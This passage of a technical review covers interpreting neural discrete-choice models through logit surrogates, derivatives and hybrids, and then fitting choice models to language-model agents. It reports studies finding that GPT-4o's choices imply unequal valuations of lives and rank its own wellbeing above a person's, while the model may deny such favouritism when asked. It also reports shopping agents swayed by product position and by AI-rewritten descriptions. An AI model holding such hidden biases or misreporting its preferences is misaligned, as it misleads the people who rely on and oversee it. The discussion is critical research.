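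The analyst can try to separate them by querying the network on invented states, such as a person at 7 a.m. who has been home for one hour. That state is realistic, but automatic generators produce many that are not. Burger used medical records in which the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei had a correlation of about 0.998. When the two were varied independently, 66 percent of the generated cases were unusual by a standard that flags about a tenth of real records. Preserving the original correlation reduced this to 12 percent.

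Generated cases can be impossible even when they preserve the correlations in the original data. In Burger's census data, about 73 percent of the people generated with bell-curve noise had impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses, with or without those correlations. For a travel policy, an equivalent would be a person at 2 a.m. who has already spent six hours of the diary day at work. The network still returns probabilities for such a state, but nothing in its training made them sensible, and a surrogate that fits them may fit the network's choices for real people less well.

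### States outside the sample

A surrogate that fits well on one set of states can also fail on another even when no features are correlated. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices from the middle 80 percent of incomes and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R-squared with the network was about 0.65 both in that range and among the highest tenth of incomes, but 0.29 among the lowest tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to strongly nonlinear behaviour at low incomes. Part of the drop could instead come from the network's predictions varying less within that group, which lowers R-squared even if the surrogate's errors are no larger.

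Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified model can make a network look either less or more capable than it is. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to close nested brackets in the right order, with up to ten levels of nesting. They then simplified the vectors that control which earlier symbols the network attends to. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns it often differed from the original, which remained almost perfect, so someone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the network. A second simplification, which forced the network to attend to a single symbol, would have led them to overestimate it, because this version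 did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting than either had seen.

They observed a similar loss of agreement in larger networks trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. These experiments simplified parts of a network instead of training a new model on its outputs, so they are indirect evidence about logit surrogates, but the suggested cause applies to both methods. A simplification fitted to familiar data may keep the features that matter most there and lose finer ones that the network needs elsewhere. A surrogate fitted to ordinary days in Singapore could likewise miss how the network responds to a person who is still out at 3 a.m. Before using the coefficients to describe such states, one can sample them, label them with the network and measure the surrogate's fidelity on them separately.

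### Substitution between options

The example of the red and blue buses showed that an MNL can go wrong when the list of options changes. This happens because the MNL assumes that the options' errors are independent. A person who dislikes buses dislikes both colours, so the errors for the two buses should be nearly identical. The MNL draws them separately, which gives buses two chances to be chosen. According to Stata's documentation, the plausibility of independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA) depends on whether the errors are independent across the options.

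A *nested logit* puts similar options in a group, or nest, and lets their errors be correlated. The probability of choosing some option in nest $m$ is

$$P(m)=\frac{\big(\sum_{j\in m}e^{V_j/\lambda_m}\big)^{\lambda_m}}{\sum_n\big(\sum_{j\in n}e^{V_j/\lambda_n}\big)^{\lambda_n}}$$

where $\lambda_m$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the options are more alike. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, uses a car and two buses that all take equally long. With both buses in one nest, their combined share is $2^\lambda/(1+2^\lambda)$. That is 67 percent at $\lambda=1$, where the model is an ordinary MNL, 59 percent at 0.5, and close to 50 percent, the share a single bus would have, as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

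Whether a neural policy has the IIA property depends on which inputs affect each option's score. Wang and colleagues distinguish fully connected networks, where the attributes of every option can affect every score, from networks that calculate each option's score only from that option's attributes and the traveller's. A higher bus fare can change the ratio of car trips to train trips in the first design, but not in the second. The Singapore network receives no attributes of the options, so its ratios stay fixed too. Suppose it gives a child on the way to school probabilities of 0.5 for arriving at school, 0.4 for still travelling, 0.06 for going home and 0.04 for another activity. If the school closes and the analyst masks the option of arriving there, the other three probabilities double, which gives the child a 0.8 probability of continuing to travel and only a 0.12 probability of going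 home.

An MNL surrogate with the same mask reproduces this behaviour in each state, but it can still misrepresent the network's aggregate predictions. For example, a network might distinguish two equally large groups of commuters. One group takes the train with probability 0.98 and each of two buses, red and blue, with probability 0.01. The other takes the train with probability 0.02 and each bus with probability 0.49. If the blue bus disappears, the network predicts that nearly all of its riders will switch to the red one, so the train's overall share rises only from 50 to 51 percent. A surrogate without the feature that separates the groups would predict 67 percent. The network satisfies IIA for each commuter but not for the population, and its prediction is reasonable because it accounts for the difference between commuters, which the surrogate omits.

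Adding the missing feature would correct this. If the feature can't be identified, a *mixed logit* can be used instead. It lets the coefficients vary from person to person and averages the logit probabilities, so it can represent a population in which some people prefer trains and others prefer buses without knowing which preference each person has. However, computing the average usually requires simulation, and the fitting objective may have more than one local optimum.

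If the network is a masked softmax in which each option's score doesn't depend on the other options, a nested logit is a worse description of it, because the nests add a substitution pattern that the network doesn't have. A nested logit helps in describing a network whose scores do depend on the other options, or in forecasting what people would do. For a forecast, the evidence about the nesting parameter $\lambda$ has to come from real choices in which prices, travel times or available options varied.

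Tran and colleagues describe a nested version of the sequential route model, which lets substitution differ between parts of a road network. They warn that a neural policy can be accurate at each step and still predict the wrong detours when a road closes. They also recommend that modellers say which kind of correlation they mean, because roads shared by two routes, persistent habits and congestion each create a different kind.

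### Rudin's objection

Rudin rejects explaining black boxes after the fact, at least for high-stakes decisions. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would make that model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust it in any of them. When something goes wrong, the user also has to check two models instead of one.

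Rudin's alternative is to use an interpretable model from the start. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. Rudin argues that such results are common when the data consist of meaningful features. In Singapore the network scored higher than an ordinary MNL, but on a measure that rewards overconfidence. An MNL with interactions and bands for duration might also close some of the gap. If it replaced the network, its coefficients would describe the model in use exactly, and fidelity would no longer be an issue. An auditor who has to examine a network someone else has already deployed doesn't have this option.

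Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an approximation can be useful without reproducing how the system works. People rely on human experts whose stated reasons often differ from the process behind their judgement, and scientists learn from models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the image. In another, explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. But they also cite studies in which empty explanations inspired about as much trust as real ones, and one in which explanations worsened the combined performance of people and AI.

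*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can contribute to scientific knowledge if researchers acknowledge their limits and test the resulting hypotheses against evidence. This argument mainly defends using a model to learn about the world. For example, if the surrogate suggests that women in Singapore leave home less readily than men, a researcher can check that in another survey. The argument gives less support to the claim that the network itself relies on gender.

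The replies to Rudin's objection deal better with the surrogate's errors in output than with its errors about which features the network uses. An analyst who can query the network can compare its probabilities with the surrogate's in any state, and so find the tenth of cases where the surrogate is wrong. The surrogate is still a useful summary if the analyst measures this error for the people and hours in question. But when two features always change together in the sampled states, comparing outputs on those states cannot reveal that the surrogate has credited the wrong one. The misleading explanations in the bail study would have passed almost any fidelity test.

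Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, and these names suit a logit surrogate. One trend in the fitted probabilities is that women at home have 0.83 times men's odds of leaving, with the surrogate's other features held fixed. But to claim that the network lowers the probability because the person is a woman, an analyst would have to change that input alone and see whether the network's output changes.

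## Can the same quantities be taken from the network directly?

An analyst who can query the network can get marginal effects, elasticities and trade-off ratios without fitting a surrogate. For a categorical input such as gender, the analyst changes that input, holds the rest of the state fixed, and records how the probabilities change. For a continuous input, the analyst takes the derivative of the probabilities with respect to that input, which the software used to train the network can already compute.

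### Derivatives of the probabilities

The formula for a marginal effect is the same as for the logit, except that the slope of the network's score $z_a$ takes the place of the coefficient:

$$\frac{\partial P_a}{\partial x}=P_a\Big(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x}-\sum_b P_b\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x}\Big)$$

In an MNL that slope is the same in every state, while in a network it varies. The elasticity, and the trade-off between an option's travel time $t$ and cost $c$, follow from the same derivatives:

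$$E_a=\frac{x}{P_a}\frac{\partial P_a}{\partial x},\qquad \text{value of time}=\frac{\partial P_a/\partial t}{\partial P_a/\partial c}$$

A network's probabilities can be very steep over a few cents and flat on either side, so an exact derivative, which describes an infinitely small change, can be a poor guide to the effect of a larger one. *Incorporating domain knowledge in deep neural networks for discrete choice models* (Haj-Yahia, Mansour and Toledo, 2025) therefore uses finite differences, $[P_a(x+\varepsilon)-P_a(x)]/\varepsilon$, with a step $\varepsilon$ large enough to matter to a traveller.

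Querying the network directly can separate the effects of features that a surrogate cannot, such as the hour and the time spent at home in the diary example. But a real network trained only on people who had been at home since midnight could have split the effect between the two inputs in any way, and a second training run might split it differently.

### One hundred trainings of the same network

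Wang and colleagues measured this kind of variation in their 2018 preprint. They used a July 2017 survey in which 2,073 people in Singapore chose between walking, public transport, ride-hailing, driving and an autonomous vehicle in hypothetical scenarios. The survey gave 8,418 usable choices, described by 25 variables. The team trained a network with five hidden layers 100 times on the same data with the same settings. From each trained network, they calculated market shares, substitution patterns, welfare changes, elasticities and values of time, without examining individual weights.

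Three of the runs had nearly the same accuracy, at 60.2, 59.5 and 58.6 percent, but very different responses to the cost of driving. In one, the probability of driving fell from 96.6 to 7.8 percent as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In another, it began to rise once the cost passed $25, where there were few data. The elasticities varied just as much, even after averaging over people:

| Effect of a 1% increase in | On the probability of | Average elasticity | Standard deviation across runs |
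|---|---|---|---|
| Walking time | Walking | −5.3 | 6.9 |
| Public transport fare | Public transport | −4.3 | 9.6 |
| Driving cost | Driving | −1.9 | 5.0 |
| Ride-hailing fare | Walking | −2.4 | 7.6 |

If the elasticities for driving were normally distributed, people would drive more as driving became more expensive in about a third of the runs. The average over 100 runs has a standard error of only 0.5, so we can be fairly confident that it is negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that averages over people or training runs are more reliable than values for a single person or run.

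Averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. The average in the last row of the table is about three standard errors below zero, which implies, implausibly, that people walk less when ride-hailing becomes more expensive. The averaged network also predicts less use of public transport as the cost of driving rises above $20.

The networks were 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the team's MNL, but this comparison may overstate their advantage. The MNL predicted that 68.6 percent of choices in the test set would be driving, but the actual share was 44.5 percent. An unpenalised MNL with an intercept for each mode matches the shares in its training data, so this one was probably missing intercepts or not fully fitted.

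### Implausible values of time

Values of time are especially unstable because they are ratios. If an extra minute lowers the probability of taking the train by 0.01 and an extra franc lowers it by 0.02, the value of time is half a franc per minute. If the extra franc lowered the probability by only 0.0005, the value would be 20 francs per minute, and if it raised the probability by 0.0005, the value would be −20. In one of the 100 networks, the median value was about $27 an hour, close to earlier estimates, but a sizeable share of people had negative values.

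Haj-Yahia and colleagues found the same problem in 7,778 responses to the Swiss survey about the Swissmetro, a proposed underground railway. The table gives values of time in francs per hour.

| Mode | MNL (one value for everyone) | Network, median | Network, share of negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 118.0 | 23.2 | 15.6% |
| Swissmetro | 84.5 | 20.5 | 31.4% |
| Car | 116.4 | 47.6 | 23.9% |

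They then trained a second network with a penalty for responses in the wrong direction. Negative values almost disappeared, and test accuracy rose from 70.0 to 71.4 percent. The median value for car travel rose from 47.6 to 91.8 francs. Two networks that predict about equally well can therefore give a planner values that differ by nearly a factor of two. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, used similar penalties on travel surveys from Chicago and London. With the penalties, more people had a probability of choosing an option that fell as its cost rose. Their share increased by about 6 percentage points, and by about 20 in small samples.

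A simple logit avoids negative values but can give a precise estimate that is wrong. Villarraga and Daziano (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, simulated choices with known trade-off ratios, some of them strongly nonlinear. The 95 percent intervals from an ordinary network contained the true average ratio 80.8 percent of the time with 1,000 observations and 93.0 percent with 10,000. For the logit, coverage fell from 74.5 percent to 62.3 percent. More data narrowed the logit's intervals around the wrong value, as White's result about misspecified models would suggest.

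All of this concerns what we can learn about travellers from a network. If we instead want to know what one particular network does, a negative value of time is a correct finding about it, and averaging over 100 other networks would hide that. The penalties do not help either, because they produce a different network.

### Checking a surrogate with derivatives

Direct queries are also a good test of a surrogate. In the Singapore travel study, the surrogate's coefficients imply that being a woman changes the log-odds of leaving home by −0.182 in every state. To check this, the analyst could take everyone in the survey who is at home between 6 and 8 a.m., query the network with the gender input set each way, and calculate for each person $i$

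$$D_i=\ln\frac{P_i(\text{leave}\mid\text{woman})}{P_i(\text{stay}\mid\text{woman})}-\ln\frac{P_i(\text{leave}\mid\text{man})}{P_i(\text{stay}\mid\text{man})}$$

A histogram of $D_i$ shows how the values vary, which a single coefficient cannot. In the example of day and night workers, the histogram for switching from morning to evening would have two spikes, at −4.39 and 4.39. When the groups are equally common, the average of $D_i$ and the surrogate's coefficient are both zero, so an analyst who compared only these two numbers would find perfect agreement and miss the difference between the groups.

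The average change in probability is also worth comparing, since log-odds can differ a lot in states where hardly anyone leaves. The fitting method makes the surrogate's average probability for women match the network's, and likewise for men, but it doesn't force the two models to agree on the average change when the same person's gender input is changed.

This test can therefore catch errors that don't show up in fidelity on the sampled states. In the earlier example of a network that uses age but not retirement, the surrogate fits perfectly but attributes the whole effect to retirement. If the analyst changes a 70-year-old from retired to not retired, the surrogate's probability of leaving rises from 0.12 to 0.5, while the network's stays at 0.12.

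The result still describes only the model. Changing the employment input alone leaves income as it was, although a person who lost a job would lose income too. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) points out that neither coefficients nor after-the-fact explanations specify how related attributes would adjust to an intervention. For a travel policy, the derivative also covers only one quarter-hour. To find the effect on a whole day, the analyst would have to simulate the day with each value of the input.

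### Building the logit into the model

Another option is to train a new model that contains a logit. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, call theirs the Learning Multinomial Logit. The score of each option is a weighted sum of some variables $x$ plus a neural network $r$ that receives other variables $q$:

$$V_a=\sum_k\beta_k x_{ak}+r_a(q)$$

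Training fits both parts together. No variable enters both, so changing a variable in $x$ doesn't change the network term, and $\beta_k$ is that variable's entire effect on the score.

Sifringer and colleagues first tested the model on simulated choices that depended on a product of two variables. They ran the test 100 times, with 1,000 cases for training and 200 for testing. The Learning MNL predicted 76 percent of the test choices correctly, compared with 66 percent for a logit without the product and 77 percent for a logit with the correct formula. Its estimates of two of the coefficients were off by an average of 7 and 15 percent, while those of the logit without the product were off by an average of 27 percent for both.

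Results on 9,036 responses to the Swissmetro survey are reported as log-likelihoods instead of accuracy. The total for the 1,802 test cases improved from −1,433 for the ordinary logit to −1,108 for a version with only time, cost and frequency in the weighted sum. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the options people chose rose from 0.45 to 0.54. The value of time implied by the coefficients fell from about 116 to 64 francs per hour.

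In *DeepLogit*, Oon, Mepparambath and Feng (2025) fit the two parts one after the other. Their data cover about 4.5 million public transport journeys recorded by smart cards in Singapore on one weekday in February 2018. They first fit a logit model of route choice with four attributes: time in the vehicle, walking time, number of transfers and fare. They then fix those four coefficients and add flexible terms, which also use the type of fare card and the land use around stations. One version adds squares and products of the variables, and another adds a Transformer.

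| Model | Validation accuracy | Fare coefficient | Walking-time coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 75.2% | −1 | −2.89 |
| Squares and products, all coefficients free | 78.7% | 0.28 | −1.12 |
| Squares and products, four coefficients fixed | 77.8% | −1 | −2.89 |
| Transformer, all coefficients free | 83.6% | −0.09 | −3.05 |
| Transformer, four coefficients fixed | 82.9% | −1 | −2.89 |

Fixing the coefficients reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a model can predict well with the wrong coefficients if its flexible part makes up for them, so the small loss is only weak evidence that the fixed coefficients are right. Oon and colleagues set the fare coefficient to −1 instead of estimating it. They also seem not to have estimated the scale of the errors, which would make the −1 an assumption about how strongly passengers respond to fares. Fixing coefficients also preserves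 any bias in the original logit. With the Swiss data, it would have kept the value of time at 116 francs.

Neither hybrid explains an existing network. If the Singapore team trained a hybrid travel policy, its coefficients would be part of how the new policy works, but they would not describe the existing network. The derivatives describe that network directly, and the MNL surrogate approximates it.

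### When the flexible part absorbs the effect

A hybrid's coefficients can also mislead when the same variable enters both the interpretable part and the network. A coefficient of −1 with a network term of $0.4x$ gives the same predictions as a coefficient of −0.6 with no network term, so the data cannot determine which pair training will find. When Sifringer and colleagues let all the variables enter both parts in their simulation, accuracy was still 75 percent, but the average errors in the two coefficients rose to 60 and 74 percent. In an example from *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the interpretable part ends up with no effect. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) describes the same risk in models that combine physical equations with a neural network.

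Keeping the variables apart only partly solves the problem, because the network can reconstruct one variable from another that is correlated with it. In Sifringer's simulations, the Learning MNL did about as well as the correct formula up to a correlation of 0.4. Above 0.8, it lost its advantage over the misspecified logits.

Fixing a coefficient doesn't guarantee that it describes the model either. In DeepLogit's version with squares and products, the walking coefficient is fixed at −2.89, yet the model predicts that more people will choose a route as its walking time increases, up to about 15 minutes. Oon and colleagues suggest that passengers accept a longer walk to reach a train instead of a bus. The model may be able to represent this because walking time still enters its flexible part. Its 4,478 parameters match the number left after removing the products of the four attributes with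 variables outside the four, but keeping the attributes' squares and their products with one another. The elasticity of the whole model revealed the problem, so it is worth calculating derivatives for a hybrid as well.

*LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) limits how quickly the network term can change, which keeps the model close to the ordinary one. After training, it also regresses the network term on the named variables and moves the linear part into the coefficients. The predictions stay the same. In the example above, the $0.4x$ would go back into the coefficient, making it −0.6. When the network term is curved, however, the best-fitting line depends on which cases are in the data, so the corrected coefficient changes with the sample, as a surrogate's does.

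## What do choice models fitted to language-model agents show?

An analyst studying a language model can write every state the model faces, whereas a travel survey covers only the states that residents happened to be in. The state is the prompt, such as a page of toothpastes with prices and ratings, and the actions are the options listed in it. Researchers have used this freedom to fit choice models to the choices of AI shopping agents and to language models' answers about the value of human lives.

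### From tokens to choice probabilities

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a softmax over its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for a single letter, the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" are soft labels. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) recorded the scores that the softmax converts into these probabilities for seven models with public weights. For five closed models, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities by sampling the answer repeatedly.

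Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B, so the analyst has to rescale the probabilities of A and B to sum to one.

Repeated sampling gives hard labels, which are noisier than the probabilities themselves. With ten draws, the estimate of a 0.3 probability has a standard error of 0.14. An option with a probability of 0.01 has a 90% chance of never appearing in ten draws, and its estimated log-odds are then infinite, as in Berkson's method. Sampling settings also change how often each option appears. A temperature of 0.5 turns a 0.7/0.3 choice into 0.84/0.16. Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their total probability reaches a limit. If the limit is 0.9 and A has a probability of 0.95, B never appears.

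Sampling is still the better method when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose 70 percent of its chains of reasoning lead almost certainly to A and 30 percent to B. The token probabilities for the two answers after any one chain are close to 1 and 0, even though the model chooses A 70 percent of the time. Buchanan and Foster used only models that answered without reasoning.

In the travel survey, a 0.3 probability of leaving could mean that three in ten people always leave. Repeated queries to a single model also remove this ambiguity. The same model answers the same prompt in each fresh session, so the variation in its choices comes from its own randomness. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) therefore fits an MNL instead of a mixed logit to a travel assistant's choices, and calculates willingness to pay from the coefficients.

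Buchanan and Foster point out that the softmax over tokens is exactly a random-utility model. This is true even when a model picks the next word of a recipe, so the formula alone is not evidence of a preference. They therefore tested whether the scores have the properties of utilities.

### A shop with random prices

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop for AI agents. For each purchase they shuffled the products on the page, altered prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags such as "sponsored" at random. They fitted a conditional logit to between 3,756 and 3,953 purchases per agent:

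$$V_i=\theta_i+\beta_p\ln(\text{price}_i)+\beta_r\,\text{rating}_i+\beta_n\ln(\text{reviews}_i)+\text{position and tag terms}$$

The constant $\theta_i$ absorbs whatever stays the same about product $i$, such as its brand.

Randomising the attributes removes the problem of correlated features. In a real shop, better products may cost more and appear higher on the page, so a price coefficient could include some of the effect of quality. In the mock shop, a product's price in a given trial is independent of its position, tags and quality, so the logit's coefficient for one attribute does not include the effect of another. Survey researchers cannot randomly assign how long residents have been at home. A toothpaste at a slightly different price is also still an ordinary product, whereas invented states for a travel network can be implausible.

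Randomisation can separate the effects of two features only if the design varies them independently. When a picture shows a shelf of labelled products, the order of the labels and position in the picture normally change together. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) describes a design that varies them independently.

The upper part of the table gives the coefficients. The lower part gives the price increase that each advantage would offset.

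| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| Logarithm of number of reviews | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall pick" tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| *Price increase offset by:* | | | |
| 0.1 more stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| "Overall pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
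| First row instead of second | about 100% | about 100% | about 17% |

The lower figures are trade-off ratios. Because price enters as a logarithm, the "overall pick" tag offsets multiplying a product's price by $e^{1.060/1.623}=1.92$ for Claude. A product with choice probability $P$ has a price elasticity of $\beta_p(1-P)$, which is close to the price coefficient $\beta_p$ when $P$ is small. For Claude, the elasticity is −1.46 at a probability of 10 percent. Allouah and colleagues note that their estimates are broadly similar to those for human shoppers.

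The three agents respond in the same direction to every attribute in the table, but by very different amounts. Their responses to position differ most. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about five times as often when it is in the second or third place of the top row as when it is in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position still mattered when they received a plain text list, in which Gemini favoured the third place and the other two favoured the first.

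A later poster from the same team applies this logit to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Price, ratings, reviews and tags have effects in the same directions, and position effects still vary between models. More reasoning may weaken position effects. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort.

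### Comparing models with different scales

A model with larger coefficients may simply choose more consistently. Buchanan and Foster's experiment shows how much this matters. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios with an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, and fitted

$$\text{score}=\kappa\,\big[\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)\big]$$

Here $\beta$ measures risk aversion and $\kappa$ is the scale. Every model was risk-averse, with $\beta$ between 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) and 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Given a choice between a portfolio with a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 and one with a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio with probability 0.67 and Ministral with probability 0.38. The scale varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4.

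One of their tests offered the same portfolio under both labels. Most models nearly always picked the same letter. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42, which is a log-odds of 0.33. Divided by Llama's small scale, this is equivalent to about 8.5 percentage points of expected return. Gemma 4's near-certain choice of one label is equivalent to at least 5.6 points, so Llama isn't necessarily the least biased. If the bias carries over to menus with different portfolios, Llama's choices may be near even only because it responds weakly to everything.

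Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under independence from irrelevant alternatives, this should not change the odds between the first two. The odds typically changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Converted to expected return, the changes are about 1.8 points for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, which again reverses the order of the two models. A new option can change every score because a language model's list of options is part of its prompt, whereas masking an action in the travel network does not change the network's scores.

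Buchanan and Foster also reversed the procedure. They calculated the log-odds implied by a chosen $\beta$, either 0.0001 or 0.0045, and trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to reproduce them. This is distillation, with the formula as the teacher and the network as the student. The trained model's choices closely matched both targets, which supports using the formula to measure risk attitudes, at least for this kind of menu.

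### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied a random-utility model to much broader questions. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They asked about each pair ten times in each order.

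Their model gives each outcome $x$ a normally distributed utility with its own mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The cumulative normal curve, $\Phi$, is close in shape to the logit model's curve. This stage uses only two numbers per outcome and no named features. By default it uses about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, chosen as the fit proceeds.

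For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice in 92.0 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for answers generated at random. Mazeika and colleagues call this score accuracy, but it measures fidelity to the model's most likely choice. A single ranking therefore summarises most of GPT-4o's answers to this prompt. The score was higher for more capable models.

To get exchange rates, they fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$:

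$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. For two goods with the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_Y}{N_X}=e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$$

On this measure, GPT-4o's choices imply an exchange rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model may deny favouring one country's people over another's.

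The exponential makes these rates very sensitive to the slope. Suppose the utilities of saving one person in two countries differ by 0.35. If the slope is 0.5, the exchange rate is 2, but if the slope is 0.15, it is about 10. A high rate can therefore mean that the model responds strongly to nationality or that it responds weakly to the number of people saved. Values of time have the same problem when the cost coefficient is close to zero.

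### Wording, order and neutral answers

The prompt in *Utility Engineering* doesn't specify what happens to the people in the option not chosen. In a public rerun of the released code, each option also stated that the other group would die. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and its exchange rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The ranking of the countries and religions compared did not change.

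The lead author replied that the original prompt was meant to compare two pieces of news about the world, whereas an explicit trade-off describes different states of the world, so the utilities could differ. He added that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned first. His reply is a reasonable defence of the utilities, but it undermines the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because the model was not offered that trade in the original prompt.

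Mazeika and colleagues had checked other changes, including seven languages, different punctuation and different option labels, and found that the resulting utilities were highly correlated. But a correlation across very different outcomes depends mainly on large gaps in utility, such as that between a kayak and an asteroid impact, so it could stay high even if the small gaps that determine exchange rates changed a lot. Framing affects other decisions too. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues found that presenting a task as a currency exchange instead of a resource allocation systematically changed models' choices.

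Option order can also affect the choice. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. They average over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and report that this improves the fit on held-out pairs. The improvement is weak evidence for their interpretation, since averaging would also remove much of an order bias unrelated to indifference.

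Averaging the choices can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model's log-odds favour outcome $x$ by 2 and the label A by 4. It chooses $x$ 99.8 percent of the time when $x$ is option A and 11.9 percent when $x$ is option B. The average is 56 percent, which looks close to indifference, but without the label bias it would be 88 percent. Buchanan and Foster average the log-odds instead. Here those are 6 and −2, which average to the correct value, 2. This method works best with token probabilities, because ten draws at 99.8 percent will usually all be the same.

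*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) offers a better test of indifference. Shopping agents nearly always chose the first of two options at the same price. For the most price-sensitive models, a price difference of at most 3.2 percent offset the advantage of coming first, so position was little more than a tie-breaker. For Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 (8B), the first position was worth more than 80 percent of the price, so indifference between the options is unlikely to explain their choices.

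Forcing a choice can also create differences that disappear when a neutral answer is available. According to *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued lives in all countries equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but valued lives in some countries more than in others on a four-point scale without one. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences, and they did so 48 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

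A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference, since developers may have trained the model to avoid ranking people. To distinguish the two, an analyst could ask the model to choose between saving one life in one country and a hundred in another. If its choices depend on the number of lives but not on nationality, it would choose the hundred, while a model trained to avoid ranking people would probably stay neutral.

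### From one menu to another

The randomised shop experiment measures how much, on average, a change in price or position alters an agent's choices among the tested products under the tested prompt. Each purchase leads to no later choices, so the coefficients are easier to interpret than those for a travel policy, which also reflect future rewards. But the average response in one menu can be a poor predictor of the response in another.

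Price sensitivity is a clear example. Suppose "nearly always" in the two-option test means 99 percent, a log-odds of 4.6. If a 3.2 percent price difference offsets this, the coefficient on the logarithm of price is about −146, some 90 times as large as Claude's or GPT-4.1's in the mock shop. The two studies used different models, but the menus probably explain much of the gap. Price can decide the choice between otherwise identical options but is one consideration among many when they also differ in brand, rating and description, so a single price coefficient cannot describe both cases.

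The form of the question can even reverse a ranking of two options. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a 2026 experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models often chose a safe bet with a modest prize over a risky one with a large prize, yet put a higher value on the risky bet. This inconsistency remained common at the highest reasoning settings. Utilities fitted to the choices would therefore often rank the two bets in the opposite order from utilities fitted to the valuations.

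Sellers will also change their listings once they know that agents are buying. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, leaving everything else the same. In three quarters of cases the product's market share did not change significantly, but one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points. In the logit, the description is part of the constant $\theta_i$, so the published coefficients could not have predicted that increase.
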